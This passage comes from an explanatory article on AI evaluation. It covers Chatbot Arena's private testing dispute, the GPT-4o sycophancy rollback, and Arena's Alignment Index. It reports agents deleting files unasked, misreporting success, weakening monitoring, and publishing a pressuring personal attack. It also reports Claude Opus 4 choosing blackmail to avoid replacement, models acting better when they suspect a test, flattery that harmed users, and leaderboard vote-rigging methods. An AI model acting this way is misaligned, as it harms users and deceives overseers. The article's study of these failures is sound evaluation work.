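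Arena can remove this kind of excess by scoring the variant only on votes cast after its release. A variant that was lucky in testing is no more likely than any other to be lucky again, so the new votes will on average give its true score. If Arena instead combines 2,000 votes from before the release with 2,000 new ones, half of the excess remains.

Real variants usually differ in how much voters like them, and fresh votes don't remove that difference. The measured score of variant k is then

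score(k) = appeal(k) + error(k)

where appeal(k) is the score it would have with unlimited votes. Suppose a developer tests 27 variants whose appeal typically varies by 20 points, and the voting error is 10. The best-scoring variant will appear about 45 points above the average one. In a fresh vote it will lose about 9 of those points and keep the other 36, because voters really do prefer it.

The chosen variant may have gained those 36 points by explaining things more clearly, in which case the developer has used Arena to find its best model. It may instead have gained them by flattering users more or writing longer answers, which exploits voters' biases. New votes from the same kind of visitor will produce a similar score either way.

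A second test with Cohere's models gives some idea of how much variants can differ. The researchers submitted two versions of Aya-Vision-32B that had both done well in internal tests, each a little better on different benchmarks. One scored 1097 and the other 1059, and nine other models ranked between them. If the published margins of error use the usual 95% level, the 38-point gap is somewhat larger than chance normally produces, so voters probably preferred the higher-scoring version.

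### Arena's reply

On the day the paper drew wide attention, Arena's maintainers replied on X that they "only publish the score for the model they release publicly". They said they had designed the policy to keep developers from just reporting their highest test score. 404 Media quotes the reply in *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*.

The rule stops developers from advertising the score of a model that nobody can use. They can still test several variants, wait for the results and release the one that scored highest. Willison (2025), in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, said he was disappointed that the reply didn't address this point. He asked for a note beside each top model showing how many variants the developer had tested and what each had scored.

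LMArena then published a longer reply that disputed several of the paper's numbers, including the size of the benefit from private testing. The first version of the paper reported a simulated gain of 100 points or more. LMArena objected that this gain resulted from the arbitrary spread the researchers had chosen when they drew random scores around an average of 1200. It put the true effect at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, falling to zero as new votes come in.

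LMArena's figure is plausible for voting error alone. With an error of 6 points, the best of 50 equally good variants would appear about 14 points too strong, and ties reduce the error further. But LMArena's estimate covers only the part of the gain that fresh votes remove. It excludes the gain from choosing a variant that voters really prefer. LMArena considers that gain legitimate, writing that a good benchmark "should help people find the best model".

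The May 2025 revision of *The Leaderboard Illusion* changed the simulation. It now simulates battles and fits the Bradley-Terry model to them, which gives a gain of about 50 points from 20 variants, although a summary box in the same version still gives 100 points from ten. A gain of 50 implies that the variants' measured scores typically varied by about 27 points. At Arena's minimum of 1,000 votes, voting error would be only about 11 points, so most of the simulated gain must come from real differences in appeal or from using far fewer votes. In practice, the gain depends on how much a developer's variants differ, and only the developers and Arena have the variants' scores.

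LMArena also rejected the test with identical copies because the paper had left out the margins of error. It was right that the 17-point gap between the copies wasn't unusual. With margins of about 21 points, two copies of one model will differ by 17 points or more about a quarter of the time. The revised paper includes the margins but keeps the argument, which doesn't depend on an unusual gap because a developer who can publish the better of two scores benefits from ordinary chance.

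The dispute over open models was mostly about definitions. LMArena wrote that open models made up 40.9% of the leaderboard's statistics, not 8.8%, because the researchers had left out open-weight models such as Llama and Gemma. In the revised paper, 8.8% refers only to fully open-source models. Adding the 29.7% for open-weight models gives 38.5%, close to LMArena's figure. Both sides agree that proprietary models received about 60% of the data.

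LMArena responded to the charge of favouritism by saying that any developer could submit as many variants as capacity allowed, and that larger companies submit more because they build more models. It had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025, two to three times as many as for xAI or OpenAI. It also said that it shows the best models more often to give visitors a better experience.

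LMArena denied that the policy was unstated, citing the rules on unreleased models that LMSYS had published in March 2024. Under those rules, developers could test a model anonymously, receive the result privately, and withdraw the model at any time. But the rules do not mention testing several variants at once. In the same reply, LMArena promised to state explicitly that every developer could test multiple variants, which supports the researchers' complaint that some had not known.

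In their slides for the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in December 2025, Singh, Nan and colleagues repeated their four main findings, on private testing, unequal data, the risk of overfitting and the removal of models. The conference abstract of *The Leaderboard Illusion* no longer names Meta, but refers to "one provider" that tested 27 private variants before releasing one that ranked second. It also specifies that the 112% gain was on Arena-Hard-Auto.

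### Which recommendations Arena adopted

The paper made five recommendations. The table compares them with the rules that Arena had in October 2026.

| Recommendation | Arena's rules in October 2026 |
|---|---|
| Publish the scores of all tested variants, with no withdrawals | Not adopted for private variants |
| Set a public limit on private variants, such as three at a time | Not adopted |
| Remove proprietary, open-weight and open-source models in equal proportion | Not adopted |
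| Choose battles that reduce uncertainty in the ranking fastest | Partly adopted, in a different form |
| List every model that Arena has removed | Adopted |

Arena still reports the results of private tests only to the developer and lets the developer withdraw a variant. But once a model is public, testing can't stop early, and Arena publishes the score when it has enough votes. Developers may test multiple variants "subject to our system's constraints", but Arena doesn't give a number. It does limit private testing overall by requiring that at least 20% of battles be between two public models and that every other battle include at least one. Private variants can therefore fill at most 40% of the places in battles.

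Arena's rules now give public models roughly equal chances of appearing, with exceptions for the quality of the ranking and the visitor's experience. The exceptions in the April version, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), included showing new and leading models more often. In July 2025 Arena improved the reweighting that corrects scores for uneven pairing, but a developer whose models appear more often still collects more conversations.

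In its *Chatbot Arena Policy*, LMArena said it would record retired models in a public list from 15 June 2025. It also promised to share all the votes behind the leaderboard from 1 July, so that outsiders could reproduce the ranking. Later in July, it released 140,000 recent conversations. Both sets of 2026 rules omit the promise of complete vote data and state only that Arena releases "a fraction of the data".

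Arena also made changes that weren't among the five the paper listed. In its reply, LMArena had said it planned to mark a score as provisional until it had 2,000 fresh votes, but only if more than ten variants were tested at the same time. The rule it introduced on 18 September 2025 is broader. According to Arena, any model that went through anonymous testing has a "preliminary" score after release until it has enough fresh votes. The rule doesn't specify how many votes are enough, or whether the earlier ones stay in the calculation. Arena can drop old votes, as it did in July 2026 when it recomputed the scores of Claude Fable 5 on four specialized leaderboards using only votes from 1 July onward.

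The clearest response to the Maverick episode is Arena's rule on listing scores before a model's general release. Arena can list a score early if visitors can already use the model on its site. The developer must confirm in writing that this model is identical to the version it will release, and must make that version available within two weeks. If the two versions differ, Arena removes the model until it can test the public one. This rule would have prevented Meta from keeping the experimental Maverick in second place while offering a different model for download. It would still have allowed Meta to test 27 variants, release the one that voters liked best, and keep the other 26 scores private.

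### Rigged votes

Dishonest voting can also raise a model's rank. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) found that an attacker could change the ranking if a site lacked bot protection and similar defences. The attacker first works out which model wrote an answer, then votes for or against that model every time. *The Leaderboard Illusion* cites two further studies with similar conclusions and notes that developers who know the hidden names of their own variants are well placed to do this. It did not investigate whether anyone had done so, because Arena removes suspicious votes before publishing its data.

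Arena already checked automatically for bots and limited the number of votes from each internet address. In July 2025 it strengthened a filter that discards conversations in which a visitor tries to make a model reveal its identity, which affected fewer than 4% of votes. It also strengthened its removal of repeated requests, and in September it added a filter for votes from people with statistically unusual voting patterns. The identity filter catches questions such as "What is your name?" but misses voters who recognize a model by its writing style. To catch them, Arena has to rely on voting patterns, and an attacker who votes only occasionally is harder to distinguish from an honest voter.

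## The GPT-4o update that flattered its users

Later in April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. The new version agreed with users and praised them so freely that the company withdrew it within days. The problem came from user feedback rather than a public leaderboard. OpenAI had added ChatGPT users' ratings to the model's training, then judged the result partly by whether users liked it.

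OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day, according to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong. Late that night, staff changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before every chat. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, was short, and Willison (2025) called it "relatively thin". The company published a fuller one on 2 May.

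Researchers call this behaviour sycophancy, which means telling users what pleases them even when it is untrue or against their interests. OpenAI said the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. In a test reported by Bloomberg and retold in *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations celebrating hunger pangs and dizziness. ChatGPT's reply included "I celebrate the clean burn of hunger; it forges me anew".

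*GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, a commentary on OpenAI's accounts, cites a Rolling Stone article about people whose delusions ChatGPT had reinforced. Such cases had occurred before the update, but the commentary argues that the update made the problem much worse. These cases are anecdotes, and OpenAI's accounts give no figures for how many people the update harmed.

### A reward for thumbs-up

OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness since May 2024. For each update, OpenAI tests many small changes separately and then combines them. In the last stage of training, several reward signals score the model's answers on correctness, helpfulness, safety, whether users like them, and other qualities. A bias in any of these signals can pass to the chatbot, as happened when training with reward models that favored long answers made chatbots write at length.

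The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI considers the signal useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But users sometimes favour agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes the update's changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

A made-up example shows how this can happen. Suppose a user asks about a weak business plan, and training adds up two signals:

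reward = primary + w · approval

A frank answer scores 1.0 on the primary signal and 0.3 on approval, and a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. With an approval weight of 0.5, the frank answer wins by 1.15 to 1.05. With a weight of 1, the flattering answer wins by 1.5 to 1.3. The totals are equal at a weight of about 0.67. Above that, training pushes the model towards flattery even though the frank answer scores higher on the primary signal.

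Testing each change separately can miss their combined effect. If a frank answer starts 0.4 ahead of a flattering one and three changes each cut its lead by 0.15, any two of them leave it ahead, but all three put it behind. OpenAI's early assessment was that the update's changes had combined in this way. Besides the ratings, the update changed how the model used fresher data and its memory of past chats, and each change had looked beneficial alone.

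OpenAI had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence that it did so broadly. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Calacci, 2025) later tested several models with two weeks of context from 38 users. Agreement increased most with memory profiles, for example by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, though the effect varied between models.

### Better served or better pleased

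If thumbs-up ratings rise from 800 to 840 per 1,000, the model may have corrected 40 answers that used to be wrong, or it may have praised 40 poor essays that it used to criticize. Ratings can rise even as the answers get worse if flattery gains more thumbs-ups than mistakes lose, because users often can't spot a mistake. To tell these cases apart, a developer needs a measure that doesn't depend on pleasing the user, such as an answer key.

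In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) had 200 people discuss policy topics, such as a four-day working week, with versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini that were given different instructions. One version was told to put accuracy before agreement while staying respectful. Users rated their satisfaction with it at 3.76 out of 5, compared with 4.41 for the standard version, and their trust in it at 3.73, compared with 4.26.

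The lower-rated, accuracy-first version was much more likely to keep a correct answer when a user argued against it. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, it finished with 81.9% of its answers correct after a simulated user kept arguing for a wrong answer, compared with 59.6% for the standard version. Without such pressure, the two scored almost the same on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam (53.0% and 54.3%), so the instructions hardly affected the model's knowledge. A developer who chose between the two by user ratings would have picked the one more easily argued into wrong answers.

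This doesn't show that people prefer wrong answers. The policy questions had no answer key, and the instructions may have changed the model's tone as well as its readiness to agree. In a second study, 198 people revised emails with the model's feedback, and those who used the franker version produced final drafts of about the same quality as the others.

Naveed and Fain also tested two deliberately sycophantic versions, and users rated neither significantly above the standard one. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) reports an experiment with 1,500 people, covering thirty kinds of decision, from investing to charitable giving. Participants found a more sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one.

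A study in *Science* by Cheng and co-authors seems to conflict with Conlon and Schwardmann's results. Its participants rated sycophantic answers higher and trusted them more, which the researchers said "creates perverse incentives for sycophancy to persist", as Mountain View Voice's *That's a great point* (2026) reports. But Cheng's team compared a flattering chatbot with one instructed not to flatter, while Conlon and Schwardmann compared an ordinary chatbot with a more flattering one. The results are consistent if approval rises with agreement up to roughly the level of today's chatbots and falls beyond it.

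OpenAI's trial users nevertheless liked the April version. The company says it focused too much on short-term feedback and did not account for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. Users may welcome praise at first but tire of it after many conversations. This explanation is plausible, but neither experiment followed users long enough to test it.

A chatbot can also help people while flattering them. Conlon and Schwardmann's ordinary chatbot gave 63% more arguments for the user's first inclination than against it. Yet people who talked to it made less extreme choices than people who decided alone, and they did slightly better on tasks with correct answers. Most of the 249 researchers Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed had expected the chatbot to push people further toward their first inclination. The result is reassuring about ordinary decisions and ordinary levels of flattery, but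 it is little evidence about what happens when someone asks for help in a mental health crisis.

### Why the release checks missed it

OpenAI tested the model on fixed prompts covering mathematics, coding, personality and general usefulness, and the results mostly looked good. Its safety tests could block a release, but they mainly covered harm by malicious users. The company also tried the model with a small number of ChatGPT users, who seemed to like it.

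Some of OpenAI's expert testers, who chat with each new model before launch, said the updated model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, but checking for it was not an explicit part of the testers' work, and some testers were more worried about tone and style. No test in the release process measured sycophancy. OpenAI was researching related problems, such as emotional reliance on the chatbot, but had not yet made that work part of its release checks.

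The company therefore had to weigh good test results against a few people's unease. It said it launched the update "due to the positive signals from the users who tried out the model", and later called this the wrong decision.

Those signals were weaker evidence than they seemed. OpenAI had trained the model partly to earn thumbs-up ratings, and then counted thumbs-up ratings in the trial. If a model learns to exploit a flaw in a measure, a test that uses the same measure will count the exploit as an improvement. The trial also tracked usage and side-by-side preferences, but flattery can raise those too. The testers' impressions were the only warning that did not depend on pleasing users.

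On a public leaderboard, someone other than the developer collects the votes, so LMArena could publish the battles of Meta's experimental Maverick and outsiders could read the winning responses. For the GPT-4o update, OpenAI built the model, chose the reward, ran the trials and decided whether the results were good enough. It had not announced the update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle, so users had to discover the problem themselves.

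The April update also harmed users. A misleading Arena score may lead someone to choose the wrong model, but the update changed a product that 500 million people used each week, some of them for deeply personal advice. Because OpenAI controlled the product, it could restore the old model in a day, while Arena took months to make style control its default.

### What OpenAI changed

In its first account, OpenAI promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction when it used feedback, to steer the model away from sycophancy in training and in the system prompt, and to let users choose among several personalities. Measuring long-term satisfaction may filter out flattery that people tire of, but satisfaction is still a form of approval, so a chatbot that confirmed a user's delusions would score well if the user stayed content for a year.

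In the second account, OpenAI said it was adding sycophancy tests to its checks before launch, and that problems such as deception, unreliability or a bad personality could now block a release. It committed to blocking launches based on indirect measurements or testers' judgement, even when trials with users looked good. It also planned an optional early testing phase for volunteers, and promised to list known limitations when it announced an update.

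Under these rules, the testers' doubts could have stopped the April release, but they might not have, because OpenAI still decides how much weight to give such doubts. In its accounts, OpenAI sets no passing score for the new tests and gives no outsider a say. The company also expects its tests to miss some problems that only appear in real use.

### What later tests found

Later tests measure how newer models behave, but can't isolate the effect of OpenAI's changes. Naveed and Fain ran GPT-5.4-mini on ELEPHANT, a benchmark with more than 8,000 requests for advice and statements of opinion. Some are Reddit posts asking whether the poster behaved badly, chosen because other people had judged that the poster did. GPT-4o checked whether each answer validated the user, avoided direct disagreement, or accepted the user's assumptions. A separate part of the benchmark describes the same conflict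 from each side and counts how often the model tells both parties they are not at fault.

| Behaviour | Accuracy first (%) | Standard (%) | Strongly sycophantic (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validates the user | 50.1 | 78.4 | 94.3 |
| Avoids direct disagreement | 54.4 | 81.1 | 90.5 |
| Accepts the user's assumptions | 20.3 | 50.5 | 71.6 |
| Clears both sides of a conflict | 19.4 | 24.6 | 62.7 |

Validation is sometimes the right response, so the ideal score on the first row isn't zero. The last row is harder to excuse, because the model gives opposite verdicts on the same conflict depending on who describes it. The standard model did this in about a quarter of 1,591 cases.

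*SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested how models respond to a user who never gives up a false belief. Another language model plays the user and argues for up to 25 turns, making a new argument each time and choosing its tactics from 23 fallacies and plain pushback. Half of the 200 conversations start from a factual error and half from a stereotype. A model is counted as collapsing when it states the false belief as a general truth in its own reply. Claude Sonnet 5 judged the replies, and a human annotator agreed with 88% of the verdicts in a sample.

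| Model | Factual errors: collapsed within 5 turns (%) | Within 25 turns (%) | Stereotypes: collapsed within 5 turns (%) | Within 25 turns (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51 | 97 | 41 | 62 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50 | 92 | 30 | 55 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42 | 74 | 9 | 21 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25 | 65 | 0 | 20 |

For each model, the factual columns include two to eight questions on which it never gave the correct position. Claude Sonnet 5 also judged itself. Few real users argue for 25 turns, so the longest runs are closer to a stress test than to ordinary use, but the models often gave in within five turns.

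For models whose reasoning the researchers could read, that reasoning still contained the correct position in 50% to 89% of the collapses they analysed, so lack of knowledge does not explain most of these collapses. In one conversation, the simulated user insisted that traffic lights detect cars with weight sensors in the road. DeepSeek first explained correctly that the sensors detect metal, then gave in on the twelfth turn. In its written reasoning, it had called agreement a lie and planned a correction, but it left the correction out of its reply.

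### One kind of sycophancy fades, another grows

In *The shelf life of LLM findings*, Queen and Zou (2026) repeated 50 well-known experiments on 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. The models' tendency to abandon a correct answer when challenged had largely disappeared, but their tendency to match praise to the user's stated preference was stronger than in the original study.

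GPT-5.4-mini shows the same split. On SycophancyEval, a 2023 benchmark, even the strongly sycophantic version wrongly changed its answer only 15.4% of the time when a user asked whether it was sure. But the standard version gave warmer feedback on a piece of work when users said they really liked it in 94.7% of comparisons, excluding ties. Conlon and Schwardmann sent 60 opening messages to 54 models from eight companies and found no clear trend over time in how much the replies favoured the user's leaning.

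Models have therefore improved most on the kind of sycophancy that is easiest to test, which is giving up a factual answer after a short challenge. Developers may have trained against such challenges, or newer models may be more confident in their factual answers. SPINE suggests the second explanation is incomplete, because models gave in under longer pressure while their reasoning still contained the right answer.

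Fixing one form of sycophancy can also bring out another. *Beacon* (2025) reports that when researchers instructed Llama 3.1 8B to disregard users' emotional framing, its accuracy at choosing the better of two answers fell from 88.0% to 78.7%. Emotional framing still caused most of its errors, and the model also began penalizing answers for their tone.

### Models that also resist good corrections

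A model can lower its sycophancy score by never changing its answers. *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025) tested this on older, smaller models trained on examples of resisting users. When the user suggested the right answers to 1,000 questions that the models had answered wrongly, the models accepted only 27% to 47% of the corrections.

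Something similar appears in newer models. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, added a claim to exam questions and attributed it either to the user or to a trustworthy source, such as a textbook. In half the cases the model had been wrong and the claim was right. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's claim 21% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 78%, so a test that only counted agreement with users would rank Opus 5 far ahead. But Opus 5 seems too reluctant to accept claims in general, and Sonnet 5 too willing. When the claim came from the trustworthy source, Opus 5 adopted it only 27% of the time, six percentage points more than when it came from the user, while Sonnet 5 adopted it 98% of the time, an increase of twenty points.

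The comparison doesn't prove that training against sycophancy made Opus 5 stubborn, because a model that is more confident in its answers would also resist both kinds of claim. Shapira and colleagues therefore changed the instructions while keeping the model the same. Prompts that warned only about deferring to users also made models less willing to accept claims from reliable sources, and the two effects had a correlation of 0.87 for the commercial models.

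They also question whether models agree with false claims in order to please users. Models moved towards a user's false claim about as much when told that only a private grader would see the answer as when told that the user would. If the wish to please is not the cause, taking approval out of the reward might reduce flattery without making a model better at weighing what users tell it.

Reply length also affects how models respond to objections. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) found that when a model can't finish reasoning, giving in to a wrong objection and accepting a right one behave like a single tendency to change the answer, and suppressing one suppresses the other. When models have room to reason, the two behaviors become distinct, and models correct themselves more often than they give in. The paper recommends that sycophancy benchmarks allow full replies and report both rates.

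## Arena's Alignment Index and models that recognise tests

Sycophancy benchmarks use staged conversations, so a model that recognises the test may behave better in it than with real users. On 8 October 2026, Arena previewed its Alignment Index, which ranks 27 models using 90,000 real sessions in which people gave an agent work to do. The index scores the agents' conduct rather than how much voters liked an answer.

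The index covers three kinds of misconduct by agents: doing something the user did not ask for, attributing a statement or fact to the wrong source, and reporting an unfinished task as finished. A 2026 report by the Chinese technology site IT之家, *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元*, gives Arena's term for the third kind in Chinese, which translates as "deceptive completion". Arena's examples include agents that deleted files without permission and others that claimed to have performed checks they had not.

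GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 were among the highest-scoring models, and Arena found that newer generations did better than older ones. According to IT之家, several OpenAI models were near the top, Opus 5.5 was sixth and Claude Fable ninth. The alignment ranking does not simply follow ability. Arena's *Coding Index* (2026), dated 22 November, put Anthropic's models in the first three places and OpenAI's best in sixth, although some of these models were newer than the preview. By then Arena listed alignment as a standing category beside coding and office work.

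### Sessions assigned at random

The sessions come from Agent Mode, a part of Arena's site where visitors give an agent their own tasks. Arena counted 160,480 tasks in one week. Writing code made up 17.5% of them, research 10.8%, and planning and brainstorming 10.6%. Arena picks the main model at random for each session and records the agent's commands, file changes and errors, along with the user's replies.

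Arena's agent leaderboards do not use pairwise votes. For each signal, such as whether the user approved the result, Arena estimates how much better or worse sessions go when a particular model handles them:

effect(m) = Σ wᵢYᵢ / Σ wᵢ − baseline

The sums run over the sessions that model m handled. Yᵢ is the outcome of session i, and the weight wᵢ corrects for how likely the platform was to draw m at the time and gives recent sessions more influence. The baseline is usually the average outcome if every model were equally likely to be drawn. Arena then averages the effects across signals to produce one ranking.

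The formula scores each model's misconduct relative to the average across models. Suppose three models misbehave in 1%, 2% and 6% of sessions. The average is 3%, so the first model is 2 points better than average and the last is 3 points worse. Adding a fourth model with a rate of 11% raises the average to 5%, so the other three each look 2 points better even though their behaviour hasn't changed. By November, Arena published its agent results on a scale like that of its chat scores, with Claude Fable 5.2 leading the coding table at 1,487. Users can't work out from such a score whether an agent deletes files once in fifty sessions or once in five thousand.

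An equally weighted average would also count a misattributed quotation as heavily as a deleted folder. There is some evidence that a single alignment score makes sense. *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026) tested 24 models on 904 staged scenarios covering 37 behaviours, from honesty to resisting manipulation, and found a general factor, meaning that models that did well on some behaviours tended to do well on others. But the estimate of that factor must be rough because there were fewer models than behaviours, and a user with valuable files may still care about only one behaviour.

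### A study of coding sessions

Random assignment is Arena's main advantage over other records of real use. Transluce's *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* examined 8,600 real sessions with coding agents. It found severe overselling, in which an agent misrepresents its success, in 1.8% of sessions (about 155). It also found agents weakening monitoring or review without permission in 1.9%. Some agents falsely claimed that a reviewing agent had approved their work.

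Transluce gives results for individual models but warns against comparing them, because each model ran on a different, non-random subset of the sessions. For example, developers may give their hardest jobs to the agent they trust most. That agent would have more unfinished work to be dishonest about, and could show a higher rate of overselling than a more dishonest agent that got only easy jobs.

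Arena's random draw removes this difference at the start of a session, but not later, because users respond to what the agent does. If they give up on a weak agent after one reply and keep giving new tasks to a strong one, the strong agent has more chances to overstep, and a rate per session would make it look worse. A rate per task would be fairer, but the later tasks may be harder than the first.

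Measuring rare behaviour also takes a lot of data. If Arena's 90,000 sessions were spread evenly, each model would have about 3,300. At a true rate of 2%, the 95% margin of error would be about half a percentage point. Two models would have to differ by roughly 0.7 points for chance to be an unlikely explanation. The index could therefore distinguish rates of 1% and 2%, but not 1.8% and 2.3%. Neighbouring ranks may mean little, as was often the case on Chatbot Arena.

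*Documented AI Agent Incidents*, from the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, lists 44 cases in which an agent took steps clearly against the user's intention. It scores each case for overreach and deception, and 25 involve both. The catalogue shows what agents have done and how serious it was, but it doesn't count uneventful sessions, so it can't show how often misconduct occurs or support a fair ranking.

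### Deciding that an agent misbehaved

Staff could hardly read 90,000 sessions closely enough and fast enough to keep the ranking current, so a language model almost certainly does most of the detecting. Some of its decisions are easy to verify. For example, the log shows whether an agent ran the tests it said it ran, whereas Chatbot Arena's votes came with no such record.

Unauthorized actions are harder to judge. A user who asks an agent to "clean up this folder" may or may not want the old drafts deleted, so the detector's verdict is a guess. Intention is another difficulty. OpenAI described one agent's deletion of a user's home directory as an honest mistake. METR's catalogue covers only deliberate acts, though accidental ones may be about as bad for the user who loses files.

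Because misconduct is rare, even an accurate detector can produce many false alarms. Suppose 200 of a model's 10,000 sessions contain misconduct, and the detector catches 90% of those but wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It reports 180 real cases and 98 false ones, a measured rate of 2.8%. If another model behaves equally well but its writing style leads the detector to flag 2% of its innocent sessions, its measured rate would be 3.8%. That gap is larger than chance would usually produce with 3,300 sessions per model. A bias in the detector could therefore change the ranking without any difference in conduct, much as earlier judges' preference for headings did.

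Eight days before the preview, Arena reported that language models used as judges prefer their own responses 70% more often than people do. A model with this bias won't necessarily miss its own false claims, since detecting them is a different task. But if the detector came from one of the ranked companies, readers would need to see its errors separately for each company's models, checked against human judgments.

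### Lowering the rate without behaving better

An agent that asks permission before every step rarely does anything unauthorized, and one that abandons difficult jobs has fewer chances to falsely claim success. The agent that did nothing and passed 38% of τ-bench's airline tasks would have an excellent record on this index. It should do badly on task completion and user complaints, which Arena measures in the same kind of session, but the alignment table alone would not show that.

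A developer could also train an agent to end every report with a warning that some steps may be incomplete. The agent would make fewer flatly false claims, but the user would not know which steps to check. An agent that instead names the step it skipped has become more honest. The detector has to tell the two agents apart, but a judge that gives credit for cautious language would reward both.

These changes would probably also affect ordinary users, because the sessions are ordinary use. This makes the index harder to game than a fixed list of questions in one respect, because a developer can't memorize next week's tasks. But the ranking depends on developers giving Arena the same model they give everyone else, which Meta did not do with Maverick.

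### How often models recognise a test

Arena announced new funding on the day it previewed the index. Arena argued in the announcement, quoted by IT之家, that fixed benchmarks fail once a model recognises that it is being tested. Research from 2025 supports part of this claim.

*Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham, Edkins and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could distinguish tests from real use in 1,000 prompts and transcripts. Gemini 2.5 Pro did so with an AUC of 0.83, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. People reached 0.92. Both did better on agents' work than on chats, which is a problem for anyone testing agents. But the researchers asked the models whether they were looking at a test, and a model that can answer correctly when asked may never consider the question during normal work.

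Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a safety report published with the model, says that the model voiced suspicion of a test in about 13% of the conversations produced by an automated auditor. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the model's internal signs of this suspicion, misaligned behaviour increased in some of the tests.

Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) found a larger difference. In one scenario, Claude Opus 4 worked as a company's email assistant, learned that it would be replaced, and could blackmail the manager responsible. The researchers asked it to consider whether the situation was real. It chose blackmail in 55.1% of the runs where it said the situation was real and in 6.5% of the runs where it said it was being tested. This doesn't prove that recognising the test caused the better behaviour, because whatever led the model to call a run real might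 also have made blackmail more likely.

*Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025), from OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, provides causal evidence that recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. The researchers trained OpenAI's o3 not to act covertly against its instructions, and the rate of such acts in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the model also mentioned being tested more often after training. When the researchers edited its written reasoning, adding awareness of a test made covert acts rarer and removing it made them more common. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from better recognition of tests, and the rate in real use could be higher than 0.4%.

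In all these results, models behave better when they suspect a test. A failure on a fixed test is therefore still informative, but a good score may overstate how well the model behaves outside tests. Mathematics tests have less of this problem, because recognising an exam doesn't help a model solve it. UK AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment*, from Britain's government institute for AI security, makes the same distinction between capability tests, which measure what a model can do, and alignment tests, which measure whether it will misbehave when it has the opportunity.

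Counting how often models mention a test probably understates how often they recognise one. When the institute tested an early version of Claude Opus 4.5, the model mentioned that it might be in a test less often than Sonnet 4.5 had, but both could tell tests from real use when asked. Fewer mentions could mean that the tests have become more convincing, or only that models mention their suspicions less often.

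### Making tests more realistic

One remedy is to build a test out of real conversations. In late 2025, OpenAI researchers described a method that takes past ChatGPT conversations, removes personal details and the final reply, and has a new model write its own. The user's messages are real, including the typing errors and vague requests that invented scenarios often lack. But the user can't respond to the new model, and if an agent's next step depends on files or websites that have since changed, the testers have to simulate them.

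OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, published on 3 December 2026, includes such deployment simulations. It combines fixed tests with monitoring during training and use, and with audits in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour. OpenAI says one limit of the fixed tests is that models can recognise them as tests.

Simulation has already provided at least one useful warning. OpenAI reported in its GPT-5.6 model card that, in simulated deployment, GPT-5.6 Sol took seriously objectionable actions slightly more often than GPT-5.5, a category that includes deleting data from cloud storage without the user's approval. This result runs against Arena's finding that alignment improves across generations, though that finding may be right as a general trend.

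Anthropic (2026) studied agents that summer under controlled conditions, looking for harmful conduct. Its report also cites a case from real use, in which a volunteer who maintained the software library matplotlib rejected an agent's code and the agent published a personal attack on him to pressure him into changing his mind. A controlled test could have included that situation only if a tester had thought of it first.

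Real sessions avoid this problem, but they rarely include requests for help with serious crimes, so the index provides little evidence of how models respond to such requests. A model may also treat a real session as a test. Arena's agents all use a recognisable set of tools and instructions, and a model that had learned to associate them with a leaderboard could behave better there, even though the user and the task were real.

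### Arena's own fixed test

Arena used a fixed test for dangerous requests on 3 December 2026, two months after arguing that such tests fail. *首份AI智能体安全榜出炉* (2026), a report by the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技, describes the method. Arena took 735 requests involving cyberattacks, fraud or invasion of privacy from 180,000 real conversations. It ran each request five times on each of 15 open-weight models, in a sandbox with no internet access, and other models judged whether they had helped.

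| Model | Complied, average of all runs (%) | Complied at least once in five runs (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Inkling 2 Small | 3.6 | – |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 8.4 | – |
| MiniMax M3.1 Flash | 44.2 | 68.3 |
| Average of 15 models | 15 | 28.8 |

Every model received the same requests, so the comparison doesn't depend on which users each model was matched with. Results ranged from 3.6% to 44.2%, so a fixed test can still separate models. Some of the gap could reflect how readily each model recognised the sandbox, but MiniMax's model helped so often that recognition can't have improved its score much.

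The repeated runs show that MiniMax's model refused some requests quite reliably and complied with others again and again, a pattern that a single attempt would miss. If every request had the same 44.2% chance of success, about 95% of them would have succeeded at least once in five runs, but only 68.3% did.

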